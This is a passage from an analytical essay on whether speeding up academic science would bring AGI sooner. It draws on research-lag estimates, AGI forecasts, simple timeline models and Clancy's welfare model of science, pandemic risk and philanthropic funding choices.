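Companies could also record where each important method in their models came from. If engineering kept getting cheaper and companies adopted more university methods, that would suggest that human ideas had become scarcer. If AI systems proposed a growing share of the successful methods and companies used fewer outside papers, human science would be losing influence. But publishing this record would show rivals which ideas work, so companies have good reason to keep it private.

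## How far faster science would move AGI, and what follows for funding it

Even if AI companies are short of ideas, a university finding can help them reach AGI only if it gets to them in time. So the effect of faster science depends partly on how far away AGI is and on the research lag, which is the time between a finding and its use.

### How long findings take to reach technology

Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to affect technology in leading economies such as the United States. He bases this on comparisons between changes in research spending and later productivity growth in related industries, and on the citations that patents make to academic papers. He then adds 54 years for the technology to spread to the average person in the world, a compromise between 48 years for health and 60 for income. He estimated these two lags by checking how many years the world trails the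 leading countries. For example, global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached in 1976.

The 74-year total makes sense for a medicine that everybody should get. AGI has to be built only once, by a company already working at the frontier, so only the first 20 years could apply to it.

The time research takes to raise productivity varies widely. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, studied manufacturing industries and found that academic research took about 20 years to raise productivity in the industries that used it. Academic technology, the more applied kind of university research, took about 10 years, while science that reached an industry through other industries took about 30. The lag can be even longer in farming. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, found that a model in which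 research affects productivity over 50 years fits American agriculture best.

Patents suggest shorter lags. Kellogg Insight reports that in Ahmadpoor and Jones's study of patent citations, the gap between paper and patent is about six years when the patent cites the paper directly, and typically no more than 20 years when the link runs through other patents. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited in patent applications* (2023) covers 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had cited 40% of them.

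An average like 3.7 years leaves out papers that have not yet been cited, so it understates the lag. The correction is large in computer science. For conference papers on computer vision and language processing, an estimate that accounts for uncited papers puts the lag at 10 to 15 years for patents and about five years for public code repositories. For the top general science journals, it is around 30 years.

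AI companies don't need a patent to use an idea, so the figure for code is probably the better guide. It is also close to the median of about four years that the eight methods discussed earlier took to go from a first paper to a leading language model. Those methods all succeeded, though, and an average idea would take longer.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a much longer estimate. In August 2026 he wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, after which major refinements may follow every six months or so. He starts counting earlier, when an idea begins to form rather than when the first paper shows it working.

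A funder who reforms science also has to wait for the reform to take effect. If it takes a year to change how an agency picks projects, three years for the new projects to produce results, and four more for a company to use them, a reform that started now would first affect AI models in about 2034.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such an AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, is 2047. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates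 progress.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, expected much earlier dates. They expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, defined as a system that can pass a fairly easy conversation test and a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and learn an old video game. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it, do well on exams in many subjects, write programs, and assemble a model car. Assembling the car makes this test harder than the institute's in one way, but passing exams is much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

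The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, pays particular attention to the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In April 2026, it put the doubling time for this length at 4 to 4.5 months. METR estimated that the best model it tested that spring could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If the length doubles every 4.25 months, seven doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about two and a half years. However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and an AI that completes half of year-long programming tasks might still fail the institute's test.

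If AGI arrives in 2032, a university paper published this year could still help, but a reform that first affects AI models in 2034 would be too late. If AGI arrives around 2050, the lag between research and its use in AI is usually short enough for the research to contribute.

### If scaling is enough

An example can show how large the effect might be, although all its inputs are only illustrative. Suppose AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's largest training runs. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, as some estimates suggest, then effective compute grows 15-fold a year. AGI arrives after

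ln 1,000,000 / ln 15 ≈ 5.10 years

Suppose science supplies a fifth of the gains in methods, again measured in logarithms, and becomes 10% faster. A fifth is close to Clancy's figure for technology in general. He estimates that stopping science for a year would eliminate a quarter of one year's technological progress. Methods would then improve 3^1.02 ≈ 3.07-fold a year, and AGI would arrive after 5.06 years, about 15 days sooner.

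Even the 15-day estimate assumes that faster science helps immediately. With a two-year lag, AGI arrives nine days sooner, and with a lag of more than 5.1 years, its date does not change.

The effect stays small under much more generous assumptions. If science supplied all the gains in methods, making it 10% faster would bring AGI forward by about ten weeks. If physical compute also grew in proportion to the speed of science, AGI would come five and a half months sooner. Both assumptions are implausible, the second because most of the growth in compute comes from companies spending more money, which better peer review would not change.

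### If one discovery is missing

Suppose instead that the chips and the money are ready, but AGI is impossible until somebody makes one particular discovery. If the chance of making it is the same every year, the wait follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the discovery is still missing after t years is

P = e^(−t/10)

if the average wait is 10 years. Making science 10% faster raises the rate of discovery from 0.10 to 0.11 a year and cuts the average wait to 1 / 0.11 ≈ 9.09 years. AGI arrives about 11 months sooner on average, more than twenty times the effect under scaling.

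With a five-year lag, the rate of discovery stays the same for the first five years. There is a 61% chance that the discovery still hasn't been made by then, and in those cases the faster rate saves 0.91 years on average. The lag therefore reduces the overall saving to 0.61 × 0.91 ≈ 0.55 years, or between six and seven months.

The 11 months is an average of very unequal cases. If faster science shortens every wait by the same proportion, a discovery due in two years comes two months sooner, while one due in 30 years comes 2.7 years sooner. Only 37% of waits last more than 10 years, but those waits, in futures where AGI was a long way off anyway, account for 74% of the average saving.

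AGI could also need both the discovery and the 5.10 years of scaling. Making the discovery in year two instead of year three would then not bring AGI any sooner, because the data centres would not be ready. Requiring both reduces the average saving from 11 months to about 10.

The calculation also assumes that the discovery can come only from the science that the funder improves. If universities account for only a fifth of the chance of making it and AI companies for the rest, making universities 10% faster raises the rate from 0.100 to 0.102, and AGI arrives a little over two months sooner.

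### Which assumption matters most

We don't know whether a discovery is missing. With a 30% chance that one is, and no lag, the expected saving is

0.3 × 10.9 months + 0.7 × 0.5 months ≈ 3.6 months

About 90% of this comes from the less likely possibility. The table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected saving in months |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
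| 10% chance that a discovery is missing | 1.5 |
| 60% chance that a discovery is missing | 6.7 |
| Average wait of 20 years for the discovery | 6.9 |
| Science supplies all gains in methods under scaling | 4.9 |
| Universities supply a fifth of the chance of discovery | 1.1 |
| Five-year lag | 2.0 |
| Twenty-year lag | 0.4 |
| Five-year lag, and universities supply a fifth of the chance of discovery | 0.4 |

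The result depends more on whether a discovery is missing than on how much science contributes to scaling. Raising the universities' share of the gains in methods from a tenth to all of them changes the result by less than two months. But if a discovery is missing, the lag and the companies' own research matter just as much. With a five-year lag and companies more likely to make the discovery, the 3.6 months shrink to less than two weeks. So even if Sutskever and LeCun are right that scaling needs something new, funding universities might barely affect when it arrives.

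The example leaves out the possibility that AI takes over the research. If AI systems found the missing idea within a few years, the very long waits that produce most of the saving would not happen.

### How Clancy values a year of science

Clancy asked a different question, whether faster science is good for people overall, but his answer depends on when AGI arrives. He measures the value of a year of science as the difference in human welfare between a future in which science continues as usual and one in which it pauses for a year. He assumes that the extra science a reform produces would be worth about as much.

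In his model, a healthy year of life in year t is worth

u = 2 + ln(y_t / y_0)

where y_t is income in that year and y_0 is income today. A healthy year at today's income counts as 2, and 1% more income adds about 0.01. Stopping science for a year has two costs, both of which come 74 years later. The income growth that comes from technology falls from 1% to 0.75% for one year, and death rates also fall more slowly for a year.

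The pause also has a benefit. Clancy expects a "time of perils" to begin around 2038, when small groups may be able to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Stopping science for a year delays this by a year, so not pausing adds a year of that danger.

He gives a simple version that takes the view of a parent. Let d be the added chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger costs 2d lifetimes. In return, the year of science improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides are equal when

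2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. Clancy estimated d from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.0021% a year, and those of 14 biosecurity experts imply 0.0385%. Both are well below 0.19%, so the benefits of science outweigh the danger.

His full model gives a similar result. He compares the return on a dollar of science with the value of giving that dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The baseline return is 331 times that value without any time of perils, 326 times with the superforecasters' figure and 239 times with the experts'. The return falls to zero when d is about 0.15%. After refining the model, his preferred estimate is roughly 70 times.

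The result is much less clear if engineered viruses could end civilisation. The biosecurity experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction was about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. Under one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that not speeding up science is better for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare.

### The chance that the present era ends

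Clancy can use past trends to value science only while the future resembles the past. He therefore assumes a 2% chance each year that those trends will stop holding. Transformative AI accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of this, some other large economic break for 0.3, and human extinction from causes other than AI for 0.08. If the trends do stop holding, he assumes we can no longer say what a year of today's science would have been worth.

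The 1.6% annual chance implies about a 27.5% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043. Clancy chose that figure from the range of 10% to 45% that an internal panel at Open Philanthropy had given for AGI by that year. The 1.6% is still close to the rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that before 2050, works out to roughly 40% over the next 24 years, or 2.1% a year. The later Metaculus date implies a much higher rate of nearly 11% a year, since it gives an even chance within about six years.

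The model also assumes that stopping science does not affect the chance of leaving the present regime, or how good life is afterwards. Total welfare in the model is

V = Σ [p^t × n × u + (1 − p^t) × n′ × u′]

The sum runs over future years, p is the yearly chance of staying in the present regime (0.98), n is the number of people and u is the welfare of each. n′ and u′ are the same quantities after the regime ends. If the pause changes none of p, n′ or u′, the second half is the same in both futures and cancels when we subtract one from the other, so Clancy doesn't need to decide whether AGI would be wonderful or disastrous. He relaxes this assumption later in the report, when he considers extinction, but the baseline returns depend on it.

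### If science does change the date

In the scaling example, losing a year of science would delay AGI by about a month, but the delay would be a year if AGI needed a discovery that could come only from that science. Even a month's delay can matter a great deal in Clancy's terms, since he values a year of science at only a fraction of a per cent of a person's lifetime welfare.

If life after AGI is twice as good as life now, reaching it a month sooner gives each person alive the equivalent of an extra month of present-day life. That is about 0.11% of a 73-year lifetime, nearly as much as the 0.125% gain from higher income in Clancy's simple version.

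But losing that month could leave less time to make AGI safe. In the parent's version, raising the chance that AGI kills everyone by 0.19 percentage points would cancel the whole benefit of a year of science. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk with any confidence. The effect on AGI could still decide whether faster science is worth it, even if AGI arrives only a month sooner.

If academic science has no effect on AI, Clancy's assumption holds and this difficulty goes away. The argument that AI companies don't depend on basic science would then support his case for funding it, but the same independence creates a problem in biology.

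### Dangers before defences

In an example Clancy gave 80,000 Hours, 10% faster science brings forward the discovery of a cheap genetic engineering technology that anybody could use with parts ordered online. If AGI still arrives in year ten, the defences it might provide come about 11 months after the danger.

If AGI came only 15 days sooner, as in the scaling example, nearly all of that gap would remain. Someone who worries mainly about AI might be relieved that faster science barely changes when AGI arrives, but this should be less reassuring to anyone worried about engineered pandemics.

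Clancy's estimates imply that, with a world population of about 8 billion, an extra 11 months of danger would mean about 150,000 additional deaths on the superforecasters' figure and 2.8 million on the biosecurity experts'. These are averages over many possible futures, most with no extra pandemic and a few with an enormous number of deaths.

The gap may matter less than it seems. AGI might not produce good defences straight away, because factories would still have to make the vaccines and protective equipment. It might also help attackers. Clancy worries that AI weaker than AGI could teach people laboratory skills that they used to learn only from experienced colleagues.

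Science also contributes to defence. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the danger from engineered pandemics to fall eventually. The biosecurity experts' answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.35% between 2030 and 2050 that such a pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity, and 0.05% after that. If faster science makes the dangerous period both start and end a year earlier, people spend no more time in danger. Clancy also discusses economic models in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so faster growth could bring safety sooner. But this would happen over decades, so it would not help much if the dangerous gap lasts only the few years before AGI.

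### When slow benefits come too late

If AGI is near, research that takes a long time to pay off loses much of its value. At Clancy's figure of a 2% chance each year that the present regime ends, the chance that it lasts another 20 years is 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in any six-year period, the chance is 0.5^(20/6) ≈ 0.10. The table applies the same calculation to the other dates in his model.

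| Event | Years away | Chance that the present regime lasts that long, at 2% a year | With an even chance of AGI within six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of perils begins | 12 | 78% | 25% |
| Today's science affects technology in leading economies | 20 | 67% | 10% |
| It reaches the average person | 74 | 22% | 0.02% |

Early AGI would also shorten the time of perils, if it helps with defence. But the benefits of science come later than the dangers, so they lose more value. The chance that the present regime lasts until the time of perils falls by a factor of about three, while the chance that it lasts until today's science reaches the average person falls by a factor of more than 1,000.

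This could change the financial case for improving science. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours a made-up example in which a funder spends $1 billion a year to make science 10% more effective. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so the improvement is like adding $36 billion a year. If each dollar of science is worth $70 to society, the gain is about $2.5 trillion, or 2,500 times the cost. If all of it arrived after 74 years, an even chance of AGI within six years would reduce the return to about twice the cost.

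That estimate is too pessimistic, because the benefits would not all arrive at once. Clancy assumes they do, since spreading them out makes little difference when the chance of leaving the present regime is only 2% a year. At 11% a year it makes a large difference, because the few benefits that arrive within five or ten years, which his model does not count separately, would make up most of the remaining value.

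Today's science may also remain useful after the present regime ends. For instance, a finding about how cells age could help an AGI develop a treatment sooner. But an AGI might make the same finding in a week. Clancy's model leaves this question open by assuming that we cannot predict the value of science after AGI.

### What a funder can do

Clancy told 80,000 Hours that nobody at Open Philanthropy proposed to make science worse, even if faster science turned out to be harmful. The alternatives were to spend the money elsewhere, such as on farm animal welfare, or to influence which discoveries scientists pursue rather than how quickly they make them.

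Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now puts far more money into preparing for advanced AI than into speeding up progress. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), spending on AI safety and related work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while others plan for a range of possible dates.

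Coefficient Giving still funds faster progress. Clancy leads its $120 million fund to speed up technology and economic growth, which supports work on scientific institutions, clinical trials, housing and energy. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed nearly three times that amount to AI safety and related work. Funding both is a sensible response to uncertainty about AGI. If AGI is decades away, better science could do a great deal of good, and if it is close, the money for safety and biosecurity matters more.

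A funder can also choose which kind of science to fund. Better clinical trials could get an existing medicine to patients within a few years, so if AGI is near, they keep more of their value than research on a new branch of physics. Work on detecting new viruses or making better protective masks could reduce the danger before AGI arrives. A funder who doesn't want to bring AGI closer could leave out research on how machines learn, the field most likely to contain any discovery still needed for AGI.

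Von Neumann doubted that harmful technologies could be separated from harmless ones, and his doubt applies to such funding choices. In the 1955 essay that Clancy discusses, he wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His example was the attempt to keep military science apart from open science, which he thought worked for perhaps five years at most.

Clancy answers that a lead of a few years might be enough. If transformative AI could come soon, having defences against engineered viruses several years before the viruses themselves would be very useful, even if the knowledge behind both later spread everywhere. Choosing between fields therefore works best when AGI is near, which is also when slow, general science loses most of its value. If AGI is 25 years away, von Neumann's objection is much stronger, because today's harmless finding has time to combine with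 others in unexpected ways.

Some useful reforms can't be targeted. Better peer review, for example, speeds up work on vaccines and on dangerous viruses alike. A funder can still combine such reforms with targeted grants, for instance by paying for virus detection alongside better peer review. The combination would help only if the detection systems were working before faster science made new viruses easier to build.
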